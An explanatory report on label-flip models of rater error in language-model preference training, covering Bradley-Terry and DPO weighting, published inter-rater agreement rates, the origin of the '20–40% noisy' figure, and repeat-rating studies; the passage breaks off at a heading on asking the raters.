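# Label-flip noise models for rater error in language-model preference training

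## What does it mean for a preference label to be flipped?

A label-flip noise model is a statistical assumption about mistakes in the data that developers use to train language models. To collect that data, developers show a rater (a person, or sometimes another model) two answers to the same prompt and record which one the rater prefers. This record is the preference label, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Some labels are wrong because a rater misread the question, lost concentration, or followed a habit that has nothing to do with quality. A label-flip model treats a wrong label as the correct one reversed, and assigns the reversal a probability. Developers who have an estimate of that probability can adjust training so that wrong labels do less damage. A separate estimate for each rater also lets them give careless raters less influence,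 which they can't do with only an average over the whole dataset.

### Preference pairs, rewards and margins

Preference data consists of pairs, each containing a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer won. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the user preferred GPT-4's answer. A flipped version of this pair would be identical except that the label would record "Jacob Zuma" as the winner.

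To learn from such records, a developer needs a link between verdicts and quality. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden reward score r, and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. A gap of 1 between the scores gives the better answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it, and comparisons can't determine the absolute level of either score.

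In the older training recipe, developers first fit a reward model, which is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single score. They choose its parameters to minimise −log σ(r_winner − r_loser) over all the pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, normally its starting version.

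Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, cut out the separate reward model. They showed that the language model which solves the penalised problem already contains the reward: up to a term that depends only on the prompt, the reward of an answer is β times the log of the ratio between the probability that the trained model gives it and the probability that the reference model gives it. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. The prompt term cancels when one subtracts the loser's reward from the winner's, which leaves the margin:

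h = β [log π(winner)/π_ref(winner) − log π(loser)/π_ref(loser)].

π is the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The margin is the log-odds that the model in training assigns to the recorded winner, and the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) is simply −log σ(h), averaged over the pairs.

Each gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of the recorded winner and lowers that of the recorded loser, in proportion to the gradient weight σ(−h). At the start of training the model and the reference are identical, so h is 0 and every pair has weight 0.5. A pair with h = 3 has weight 0.05, and one with h = −3 has weight 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues described this as "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong", and found that a naive version without the weight could make the language model degenerate.

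This weighting is sensible when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still orders wrongly, but it is harmful when a label is flipped. Suppose training has brought the model to a log-odds of 3 in favour of the Ramaphosa answer. The correctly recorded pair then has a weight of about 0.05. A copy with "Jacob Zuma" as the winner has h = −3 and a weight of about 0.95, twenty times as much. As the model gets better at the task, the remaining wrong labels therefore have more influence on its updates. The reward-model loss has the same form, so it has the same problem.

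### The flip model and its four forms

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe labelling as two stages. The rater first forms a verdict that follows the Bradley-Terry model and favours answer A with probability p. Something external, such as a distraction or a malicious edit to the data, then reverses the verdict with probability ε, the flip rate. The dataset shows only the result, in which A wins with probability

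q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The first term counts the verdicts for A that survived, and the second counts verdicts for B that turned into verdicts for A. The formula is easier to read after rearrangement:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½).

Flipping labels at a rate ε leaves an even preference unchanged and shrinks every other probability's distance from ½ by the same factor. At a flip rate of 10%, a true preference of 0.95 is observed as 0.86, and one of 0.60 as 0.58. The observed preference always stays between ε and 1 − ε, however lopsided the true one is. At ε = ½, the labels carry no information. Above ½, they tend to favor the less preferred response, and a developer who knew this could recover the signal by reversing them all.

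All four common forms of the model share this structure and differ in what ε may depend on. The simplest has **one rate for the whole dataset**. According to Xu and colleagues, most earlier work on robust preference training assumed this, including two modified DPO losses, cDPO and rDPO. The developer needs only one number and no information about who gave which label.

The flip rate can also depend on the direction of the label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) uses two rates, ε₀ for verdicts that truly favour A and ε₁ for verdicts that truly favour B, so that q = (1 − ε₀)p + ε₁(1 − p). *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rater who systematically favours GPT-4's answers over GPT-3's regardless of quality. The two rates would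 differ for this rater if the GPT-4 answer were always listed first, because every error would then favour the first answer.

They also show that a developer can remove the distinction between the two error rates by swapping the two answers at random and reversing the label with each swap. Swapping the answers only changes the sign of the reward difference, so the loss on the data stays the same, while the two error rates merge into one weighted average. In their worked example, the first answer is truly better in 80% of pairs, and those labels never flip. In the other 20%, where the second answer is better, the labels flip half the time. After random swapping, the flip rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% in both directions.

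Shuffling evens out the error rates between positions, but it does not spread the errors evenly over the data. The GPT-4 enthusiast's mistakes still fall only on pairs where the GPT-3 answer was better, and a reward model that can detect GPT-4's style from the text can learn to reward that style as if it were quality. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) includes simulations of roughly this kind of flip, concentrated along a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 40% of the labels flipped, none of the methods compared recovered the direction of the true preference.

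A third possibility is **a separate rate for each comparison**. Xu and colleagues argue that the chance of an error must depend on what the rater is reading. For example, long answers are hard to read attentively, and convoluted ones are hard to judge. They make ε a logistic function of the answers' lengths, their perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model), and the rewards implied by the model being trained. A formula like this is necessary because a free flip rate for every pair would add as many unknowns as there are labels, and a developer could dismiss any inconvenient label as a flip.

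Finally, **each rater can have their own flip rate**. Rater j has reliability η_j, the probability that their label matches the true preference, and flip rate 1 − η_j. This model needs a dataset that records who gave each label. The standard DPO record contains only the prompt, winner and loser.

Liu and colleagues describe a common alternative to flip models in which each rater has a rationality parameter that multiplies the reward gap before the logistic function turns it into a probability. The two kinds of model differ on easy questions because flips continue even when the answer is obvious. At a reward gap of 8, a rater whose parameter halves the gap picks the better answer 98% of the time, while a rater with a 10% flip rate picks it only 90% of the time.

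### Where the idea comes from

Researchers assigned a fixed probability of error to human feedback before they used such feedback to train language models. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) did so in interactive reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error while a person watches and comments. The programs played small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and could receive the label "right" or "wrong" after a move. In the model, the teacher knows the correct move, but noise between teacher and program can flip the label. The consistency parameter C is the probability that a label is correct, so C = 1 − ε in this report's notation.

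From C one can work out how far to trust a move. If the move really is the right one, each "right" label has probability C and each "wrong" label has probability 1 − C. If it is not, the two probabilities trade places. Pairs of contradictory labels cancel, so only Δ matters, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, the probability that the move is right is

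C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Take C = 0.8, the value in the paper's "moderate" test case. One "right" label gives a confidence of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. A net two gives 0.94, and a net three gives 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) = 0.985, whether it came from three labels that agreed or eleven that split seven to four. With a far less reliable teacher, at C = 0.55, the same confidence takes a net 21 labels. As long as C is not exactly one half and the feedback keeps coming, the program can identify the right move with a probability that approaches 1.

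However, the experimenters supply C; the program does not measure it. Griffith and colleagues tested the effect of supplying the wrong value, using a simulated teacher with a true consistency of 0.8. When they set C to 0.55, the program learned hardly faster than with no feedback at all. When they set it to 1.0, the program learned faster in these two games, but they warned that overestimates can lead to poor behaviour, especially if feedback is rare. They also thought that a static C might be insufficient for real people, and left estimating it during learning to future work. Six years later, in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019) still set consistency themselves, this time for artificial trainers that advised a simulated robot on how to clean a table.

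The formula is most useful when the same choice is labeled many times, as when a game-playing program keeps returning to the same situation and labels on the same move accumulate. Language-model data rarely works like this. Liu and colleagues contrast it with classical ranking problems, in which the same fixed items are compared repeatedly, whereas language-model answers are generated afresh and the comparisons depend on the prompt. Most pairs get one label, so Δ is 1 and the formula returns C. At C = 0.8, it gives every recorded winner an 80% chance of being the true one, whether or not the label was flipped. Any reason to doubt a particular label has to come from outside the pair, either from what the model has learned on similar pairs or from the rater's record on other questions.

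*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) introduced a flip rate to reward learning. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to their choices. The researchers also assumed that the human responds uniformly at random on 10% of comparisons. Half of random answers are right by chance, so this is equivalent to a flip rate of 5%. The predicted probability becomes 0.9p + 0.05, which is what the flip formula gives for ε = 0.05.

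"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" assumes that every contractor has the same 10% chance of choosing between two clips at random, so the predicted probability of either choice never falls below 5%. It makes this assumption because human raters have a constant chance of error, which does not shrink to zero when the difference in reward becomes extreme. The plain Bradley-Terry model does not account for this constant error. If the reward model scores two clips 10 points apart and the contractor picks the worse one, the plain loss is about 10, and the quickest way to reduce it is to distort the scores. With the 5% floor, the loss on any single choice cannot exceed about 3.

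### Flips and close calls

A label can be surprising without being flipped. As *B-Pref* (2021) notes, fitting the Bradley-Terry predictor already assumes a teacher who chooses somewhat at random. That randomness is part of p, before any flip. When two summaries are equally good, p is one half, and two raters who choose differently have both answered correctly. When p is 0.6, four raters in ten will pick the less popular answer without making a mistake. For the question about the South African president, however, p is close to 1, so a label favoring "Jacob Zuma" is almost certainly an error.

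Observed labels do not separate the true preference p from the flip rate ε. Suppose 60% of raters choose answer A. The raters may label reliably and have a mild preference for A (p = 0.6, ε = 0), or they may all prefer A but often mislabel (p = 1, ε = 0.4). A true preference of 0.7 with a flip rate of 25% also gives 60%. Having many raters label the same pair would give a precise estimate of q, the probability that a rater's label favors A, but would still leave p and ε undetermined. Raw disagreement between raters is therefore not an error rate.

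The format of the data can make this worse. Christiano and colleagues let contractors mark two clips as equally good, which was recorded as a label split evenly between them, or as impossible to compare, which excluded the pair. In a DPO record, one response must be marked as preferred, so an arbitrary choice between two decent answers is recorded in the same way as a choice of a correct answer over one with a plain factual error.

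Flips are also harder to correct when the original choice was close. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reports simulations in which flips occurred only on pairs whose true reward gap exceeded some threshold. As the threshold rose, the proposed method came close to detecting all of them. Flips on close calls, however, "cannot be undone by any method". At exactly p = ½, a flip does no harm on average, because q is ½ whatever ε is. But when p is perhaps 0.7 or 0.8, a reversed label does mislead the model, and it looks just like an honest minority opinion.

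## How often do raters agree about language-model answers?

Two raters who compare the same pairs of language-model answers usually pick the same winner between two thirds and four fifths of the time. Two raters who guessed at random would agree on about half the pairs, so raw agreement of 50% is no better than chance. A careful rater paired with one who guesses would also agree about half the time, so 50% agreement doesn't rule out that one of them was paying attention.

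### Taking out the agreement that comes from chance

Cohen's kappa rescales raw agreement so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each chose answer A at their usual rate but without looking at the answers. Suppose they judge ten pairs. Both choose A on four pairs, both choose B on four, and they disagree on the last two, with each rater choosing A once. Their raw agreement is 80%. Each rater chose A on five of the ten pairs, so the expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%, and κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

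Kappa is made for two raters who label the same items. Krippendorff's alpha also works with more raters, with missing labels, and with rating scales on which a gap of three points should count for more than a gap of one. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement).

The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random, without replacement, from the pool of all labels differ. In the example, the pool holds ten As and ten Bs. After the first draw, ten of the remaining nineteen labels are the other letter, so the probability is 10/19, or 0.53. The raters disagreed on 0.2 of the pairs, which gives α = 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. The small difference from kappa disappears as the number of pairs grows. Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than randomly shuffled labels would.

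Neither statistic distinguishes good judgement from a shared habit. Two raters who ignore the content and independently pick the longer answer 90% of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. If the longer answer is equally likely to come first or second, the agreement expected by chance is 50% and kappa is 0.64, which is higher than in most of the real datasets below.

### Published agreement rates

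In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had freelancers pick the best of four texts and measured how often a freelancer and one of the researchers made the same choice. The agreement rates were below 50%, but guessing would have produced only 25%.

Later projects mostly had raters compare outputs in pairs. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, hired and trained raters to compare summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences. They measured agreement among the raters who supplied the training data and, separately, among raters hired to check whether other people also liked the model's answers. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues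 (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected about 3,000 votes on six models' answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability.

Newer figures come from *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models; *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for instruction following; and *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for generating preference data and applies it to Chinese. The last column of the table shows kappa values calculated from the raw agreement rates, assuming that raters who guess choose each option equally often.

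| Study | Raters | Options, and agreement by guessing | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | One researcher, one freelancer | Best of four, 25% | 44% | 0.25 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | One researcher, one freelancer | Best of four, 25% | 38% | 0.17 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained freelancers, usually one per pair | Two, indifferent votes dropped, 50% | 72% | 0.44 |
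| Ouyang and colleagues, training raters | Contractors who passed a screening test | Two, 50% | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, separate group | Contractors without a screening test | Two, 50% | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| Zheng and colleagues, with ties | 58 people, mostly graduate students | Two or a tie, 33% | 63% | 0.45 |
| Zheng and colleagues, without ties | The same people | Two, 50% | 81% | 0.62 |
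| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students | Two, 50% | 70% | 0.40 |
| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students | Two, 50% | 86% | 0.72 |
| *HREF* | Four per pair, from a screened group of 16 | Two, 50% | 67% | 0.34 |
| Jin and colleagues | Three PhD students per pair | Two or a tie, 33% | 77–80% | 0.65–0.70 |

These agreement rates often come from a small part of the data. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison to cover more comparisons, and agreement can't be measured on a comparison with only one label. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let them compare raters with one another.

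Jin and colleagues present their result as an improvement on the 60–75% agreement they say is common in earlier work, citing a 2022 paper from Anthropic, the InstructGPT paper and the UltraFeedback dataset. The contrast is weaker than it looks because InstructGPT's separate group of raters had already reached 77.3%. Jin and colleagues also used only 300 pairs, so each of their rates has a sampling error of about five percentage points either way.

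### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation in agreement comes from the pairs rather than the raters. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, where both summaries were sampled from the same model. They agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, where one summary came from a weaker model and the other was written by a person. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

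Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in MT-Bench, where human raters and GPT-4 acting as a judge agreed on 70% of votes when the competing models were about equally strong, and on nearly 100% when one model was far better. Agreement among the raters in *HREF* ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% depending on the kind of task. The gap between helpfulness and harmlessness in *RMB* may have a similar cause, if a harmful answer is easier to spot than the more helpful of two decent ones.

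A developer can therefore raise the agreement rate by pairing strong models with weak ones, without any rater becoming more careful. This may have raised the rate for Jin and colleagues, whose answers came from 65 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters. For each prompt they kept five varied answers, always including GPT-4's. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a case study in summarization, warns against maximising agreement for its own sake, because a model may learn only superficial lessons from the comparisons that remain.

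Dropping ties also has a large effect, raising agreement on MT-Bench from 63% to 81%. Part of the increase is due to chance, since raters who guess agree a third of the time with three options and half the time with two. But chance-corrected agreement also rises, from 0.45 to 0.62, because dropping ties removes the pairs on which at least one person saw no clear winner, and people are most likely to differ on those pairs. This reduces the number of human comparisons from 721 to 479, so the 81% describes only the two thirds of the data that were easier to judge.

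#### Expert raters

There is little evidence that specialists agree with one another more than crowd workers do. On the same type of summary pair, Stiennon and colleagues, who wrote the instructions for their hired raters, agreed with those raters 77% of the time (± 2 points) and with each other 73% of the time (± 4 points). Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, found that human raters matched domain experts about 70% of the time, while a group of AI raters matched them about 64% of the time.

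Splitting a judgement into smaller questions doesn't remove the disagreement. *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, had experts mark whether each item on a checklist was present in answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two experts reached a kappa of 0.589. That is higher than most of the values in the table, but the experts were checking for specific content rather than choosing a favourite.

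The lowest figures come from psychiatry. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, asked three certified psychiatrists to score 360 answers to mental-health prompts on eight factors. They measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40 for acceptable reliability. Krippendorff's alpha for one factor was −0.203, which means the psychiatrists disagreed about 20% more than if their scores had been shuffled at random. They disagreed most on answers about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer can do the most damage, and least on answers about ADHD.

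These numbers don't apply directly to preference pairs. The psychiatrists gave scores on a five-point scale, and some were consistently stricter than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points. Such differences can lower agreement on scores without changing which of two answers a rater prefers. However, interviews suggested that the psychiatrists also had different priorities. For example, one put safety first while another cared more about keeping the user engaged, and a difference like that could easily reverse a preference.

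#### Screening

Developers also try to improve agreement by choosing their raters. There are several ways to do it:

- **Hidden test questions.** Ziegler and colleagues had their contractor mix questions with known answers into the real work, keep a running estimate of each rater's performance, and throw away data from poor raters.
- **Training and dismissal.** Stiennon and colleagues put new raters through paid training on a shared set of summaries. They kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, and later fired the lowest performers.
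- **An entrance test.** *HREF* required at least nine correct choices out of ten on pairs with an obvious winner. Fifty people took the test, and the researchers recruited 16.
- **A cutoff for agreement with the developers.** According to Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the InstructGPT team used a soft threshold of 75%, and also tested how candidates handled sensitive prompts.

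For its 2022 dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, Anthropic chose raters mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. It did not filter them on agreement, though it banned a few who supplied very poor data. Coyne quotes the company's hope that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset that was checked more.

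The published rates show no clear benefit from screening. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed less often (72.6 ± 1.5%) than the group that had taken no test (77.3 ± 1.3%), though this wasn't a controlled comparison and the two groups may have judged pairs of different difficulty. The raters in *HREF* had all passed the entrance test, yet their agreement was among the lowest in the table for two options. A test made of easy pairs can catch people who aren't reading, but it reveals little about how raters will judge two answers of similar quality.

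Stiennon and colleagues also found that removing raters with lower agreement rates after the fact did not make their reward model more accurate. Taking the majority choice of three raters did improve the labels, raising agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

### Papers without agreement figures

Many papers don't give readers the data to make comparisons like these. Jafari and colleagues cite a review of major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which found that most of the papers' methodology sections contain no statistics on agreement between raters. Readers therefore can't check the assumption about the labels that training relies on.

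Coyne gives a principled reason why a developer might leave the figure out. Agreement is a sensible check when raters are supposed to apply the developer's standards to new cases or report a fact, but not when they are supposed to represent the range of opinion in a population, because a representative sample should include the population's disagreements. In many projects, developers never decide which of these jobs they are giving their raters. For example, the InstructGPT instructions used the criteria "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne points out a rater could read as a request for company policy, community standards or a personal opinion. He suggests that such instructions may partly explain why agreement is often low.

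### Where the "20–40% noisy" figure comes from

Papers on noisy preferences often start from the claim that 20–40% of preference labels are wrong. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) contains an influential version of this claim. It defines a preference as noisy if it disagrees with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice, and supports the 20–40% figure with a table of rates from earlier papers. Only one row of that table concerns human raters, and it gives a noise rate of 19–37% for MT-Bench.

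The noise rates of 19% and 37% come from subtracting the MT-Bench agreement rates from 100%. Raters agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included. But Zheng and colleagues had no ground truth for these votes. They measured how often one rater differed from another, and when two raters choose opposite answers, at most one of them can be wrong. The 37% figure also counts every case in which one rater called a tie and the other named a winner. Gao and colleagues attribute the labels to "crowd workers", but Zheng and colleagues describe the same people as experts, more skilled than the average crowd worker.

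The other rows show how often machines disagreed with people. The range for AI judges on MT-Bench is 15–34%, which is again 100 minus the rates at which GPT-4 agreed with people (85% without ties and 66% with them). The rates for trained reward models range from 21.3% on Reddit summaries to 36.8% on the data Meta collected for its Llama 2 models. When a reward model disagrees with a human label, the model may be wrong, so its disagreement rate can't serve as an estimate of how many human labels are flipped.

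Later papers made the evidence look broader than it is. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) write in *ROPO*, which presents a method for training on noisy preferences, that many recent studies have observed noise of 20–40%. They cite seven papers: the one by Gao and colleagues and the six that Gao and colleagues used for their table. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *How Humans Help LLMs* that noise exceeds 20% in many datasets. They cite four papers, all of which appear in the same table as sources for reward models.

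The number has also influenced how people train models. Liang and colleagues recommend discarding the 20% of preference pairs with the highest model loss. They tried discarding 10%, 20% and 30%, and the two larger amounts worked better. To explain this, they cite Gao and colleagues for the claim that preference data generally contains 20–30% noise.

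## How much of the disagreement is error?

Subtracting an agreement rate from 100% doesn't give a flip rate, even if every disagreement is somebody's mistake. Suppose each pair has one right answer, and each of two raters independently gives the wrong one with probability ε. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε).

Solving for ε, and assuming that raters are right more often than wrong, gives

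ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

Agreement of 73%, roughly the rate among the raters who trained InstructGPT, implies a flip rate of about 16%. Agreement of 63% implies about 25%, and the 81% agreement on MT-Bench with ties excluded implies 11%. The flip rate is lower than the disagreement rate because either rater's error can cause a disagreement.

### The same agreement without any mistakes

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but people's preferences split 84 to 16 on every pair. Two raters picked at random agree with probability 0.84² + 0.16² = 73%. This is the same calculation as before, except that 0.16 is now the share of people who prefer the less popular answer.

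Flips and real differences can also mix. If a share p of people truly prefer answer A and labels flip at rate ε, two raters agree with probability ½ + 2(1 − 2ε)²(p − ½)². Many combinations give the same result:

| Flip rate | True preferences | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Everyone prefers the same answer | 73% |
| 8% | 90 to 10 on every pair | 73% |
| 0% | 84 to 16 on every pair | 73% |
| 0% | Unanimous on 46% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | 73% |

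A developer who mistakes real disagreement for rater error will train the model on the wrong preferences. For example, if the population really splits 84 to 16 and the developer corrects for a 16% flip rate, the corrected data will show unanimous support for the majority's answer.

The conversion also assumes that the two raters are equally careful. If one has a flip rate of 5% and the other 24%, they too agree 73% of the time, but a developer who has only the average flip rate can't tell which rater to discount, or by how much. The conversion assumes independent mistakes as well, so a shared habit, such as picking the longer answer, would make the estimated flip rate too low.

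### Asking the same person twice

One way to separate slips from differences of opinion is to show a rater the same pair again. If the rater's opinion is stable and slips occur independently with probability ε, the two labels match with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε), regardless of other raters' opinions.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind. Its participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 34 of the 46 cases (74%) where they had first called the answer "much better" and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

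By the formula, 68% corresponds to a flip rate of 20%. These participants were judging answers to their own questions, so differences between people can't explain the result. Slips could explain it, but so could close choices. A rater who finds a choice close, and would pick answer A on 80% of occasions, also repeats their choice 68% of the time. The weaker consistency of "slightly better" choices fits this second explanation, although with so few pairs the gap could be chance. Strong preferences are harder to explain this way, since a quarter of them weren't repeated three days later. Some of those raters may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other answer, which also counts as a mismatch.

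A repeat test, in which the same rater compares the same answers twice, can also miss errors. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or who misunderstands the question the same way both times, will look perfectly reliable.

Measuring consistency within and between raters on the same task is more informative. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measured both for ratings of how similar two answers are, on a five-point scale. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the answers in reverse order, every new rating was within one point of the old one. Two different raters were within one point of each other on only 78–84% of pairs, depending on the kind of similarity. Most gaps of more than one point in that dataset therefore seem to reflect lasting differences between raters. However, judging similarity is a different task from choosing a favourite,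 and the ChatGPT users were much less steady.

#### Near-repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

Most preference datasets contain no deliberate repeats. In a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored answers from language models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

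The researchers used a language model to convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They counted two prompts as similar if their embeddings had a cosine similarity (maximum 1) of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a rater inconsistent on a pair of similar prompts if the rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points. The median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their pairs, and the median PluriHarms rater on 36.7%.

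The PRISM figure is a poor estimate of rater error because the similarity test compared only prompts, and PRISM contains different models' answers to the same prompt. As the rule is described, someone who scored the "Jacob Zuma" answer 10 and the Ramaphosa answer 90 would count as inconsistent, even though they had noticed which answer was right. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues list, only 65 involved the same answer, and only 44 involved the same answer from the same model.

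The counts are also hard to reconcile. Those 136 pairs came from 683 candidates, a rate of 20%, far below the median rater's 56.4%. In a robustness check with the same cutoff, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, or 55%, which is much closer to that median.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. Its 673 comparisons come from seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of those pairs differed in how harmful they were. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, while its partner asked what personal details the school keeps about its pupils. A careful rater could score these differently. On the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of raters' scores were more than 15 points apart and 17% were more than 30 apart. This is better evidence of instability, though one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

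The 44 exact repeats in PRISM are the clearest cases. One rater saw the prompt "Hello" answered with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers sorted the 44 cases by reading them:

- **Non-attitudes (25 cases).** The rater had no real preference but had to enter a number, as with the greeting.
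- **Constructed preferences (14 cases).** The rater made up their mind on the spot, and different considerations stood out each time. The Kanye West answer can seem balanced on one day and evasive on another.
- **Measurement artifacts (4 cases).** The rater apparently misread the answer or misunderstood the task. One gave 47 and then 1 to an answer that just repeated the prompt.
- **Unsettled preferences (1 case).** The rater seemed to care about the question but hadn't reached a firm view.

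Only the four artifacts look much like flips, in which a rater has a verdict but records something else. A rater with a non-attitude has no true preference to reverse. The researchers selected these cases because the scores differed, so the proportions describe inconsistent ratings and don't show how common any of the problems are overall. They also acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce the same scores. The scores are for single answers, so a rater who became 20 points more generous between sessions might still have picked the same winner in every pair.

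Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether some people are inconsistent raters, which matters for any plan to discount them. For each PluriHarms rater, they divided the variance of the rater's scores on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance in random groups of the same rater's scores. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of this ratio. Differences between themes accounted for more than four times as much of the ratio's variance as differences between raters. A rater's reliability on one topic may therefore be a weak predictor of their reliability on another. The measure is crude, though, because prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, and a rater whose scores reflect this will have a higher ratio.

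Removing the less consistent raters would also change the average opinion, because the more consistent half scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. The researchers say it is still unknown whether weighting raters by consistency produces better reward models.

### Why raters disagree

Repeat tests measure how consistent each rater is, but not why two consistent raters choose different answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied the reasons in two datasets that keep several people's labels for each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters favoured different answers on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out those where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. On 11% and 15% of pairs respectively, at least one rater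 on each side considered their choice significantly better, so not all the disagreements were close calls.

The researchers read 100 of the disputed pairs from each dataset to draw up a list of causes, and three of them then labelled another 50 from each. A pair could have several causes. The most common ones outside refusals were:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
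| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Mistakes in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

In 20% of MultiPref's disputed pairs, both answers were refusals and the raters disagreed about which was better. "Mistakes in an answer" refers to errors by the language model, which one rater may have missed or considered less serious, so it does not measure the rate of rater error.

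Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than rater error. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that most disputed pairs contain something reasonable people could disagree about. All ten causes they list are features of the prompt or the answers, and none covers rater inattention. If someone clicked at random on a pair with one long answer and one short one, the researchers would probably attribute the disagreement to length. Ruling this out would require checking how often pairs that raters agreed on also differ in length, or asking the raters for their reasons. The researchers' agreement with each other about the causes was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

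#### Asking the raters

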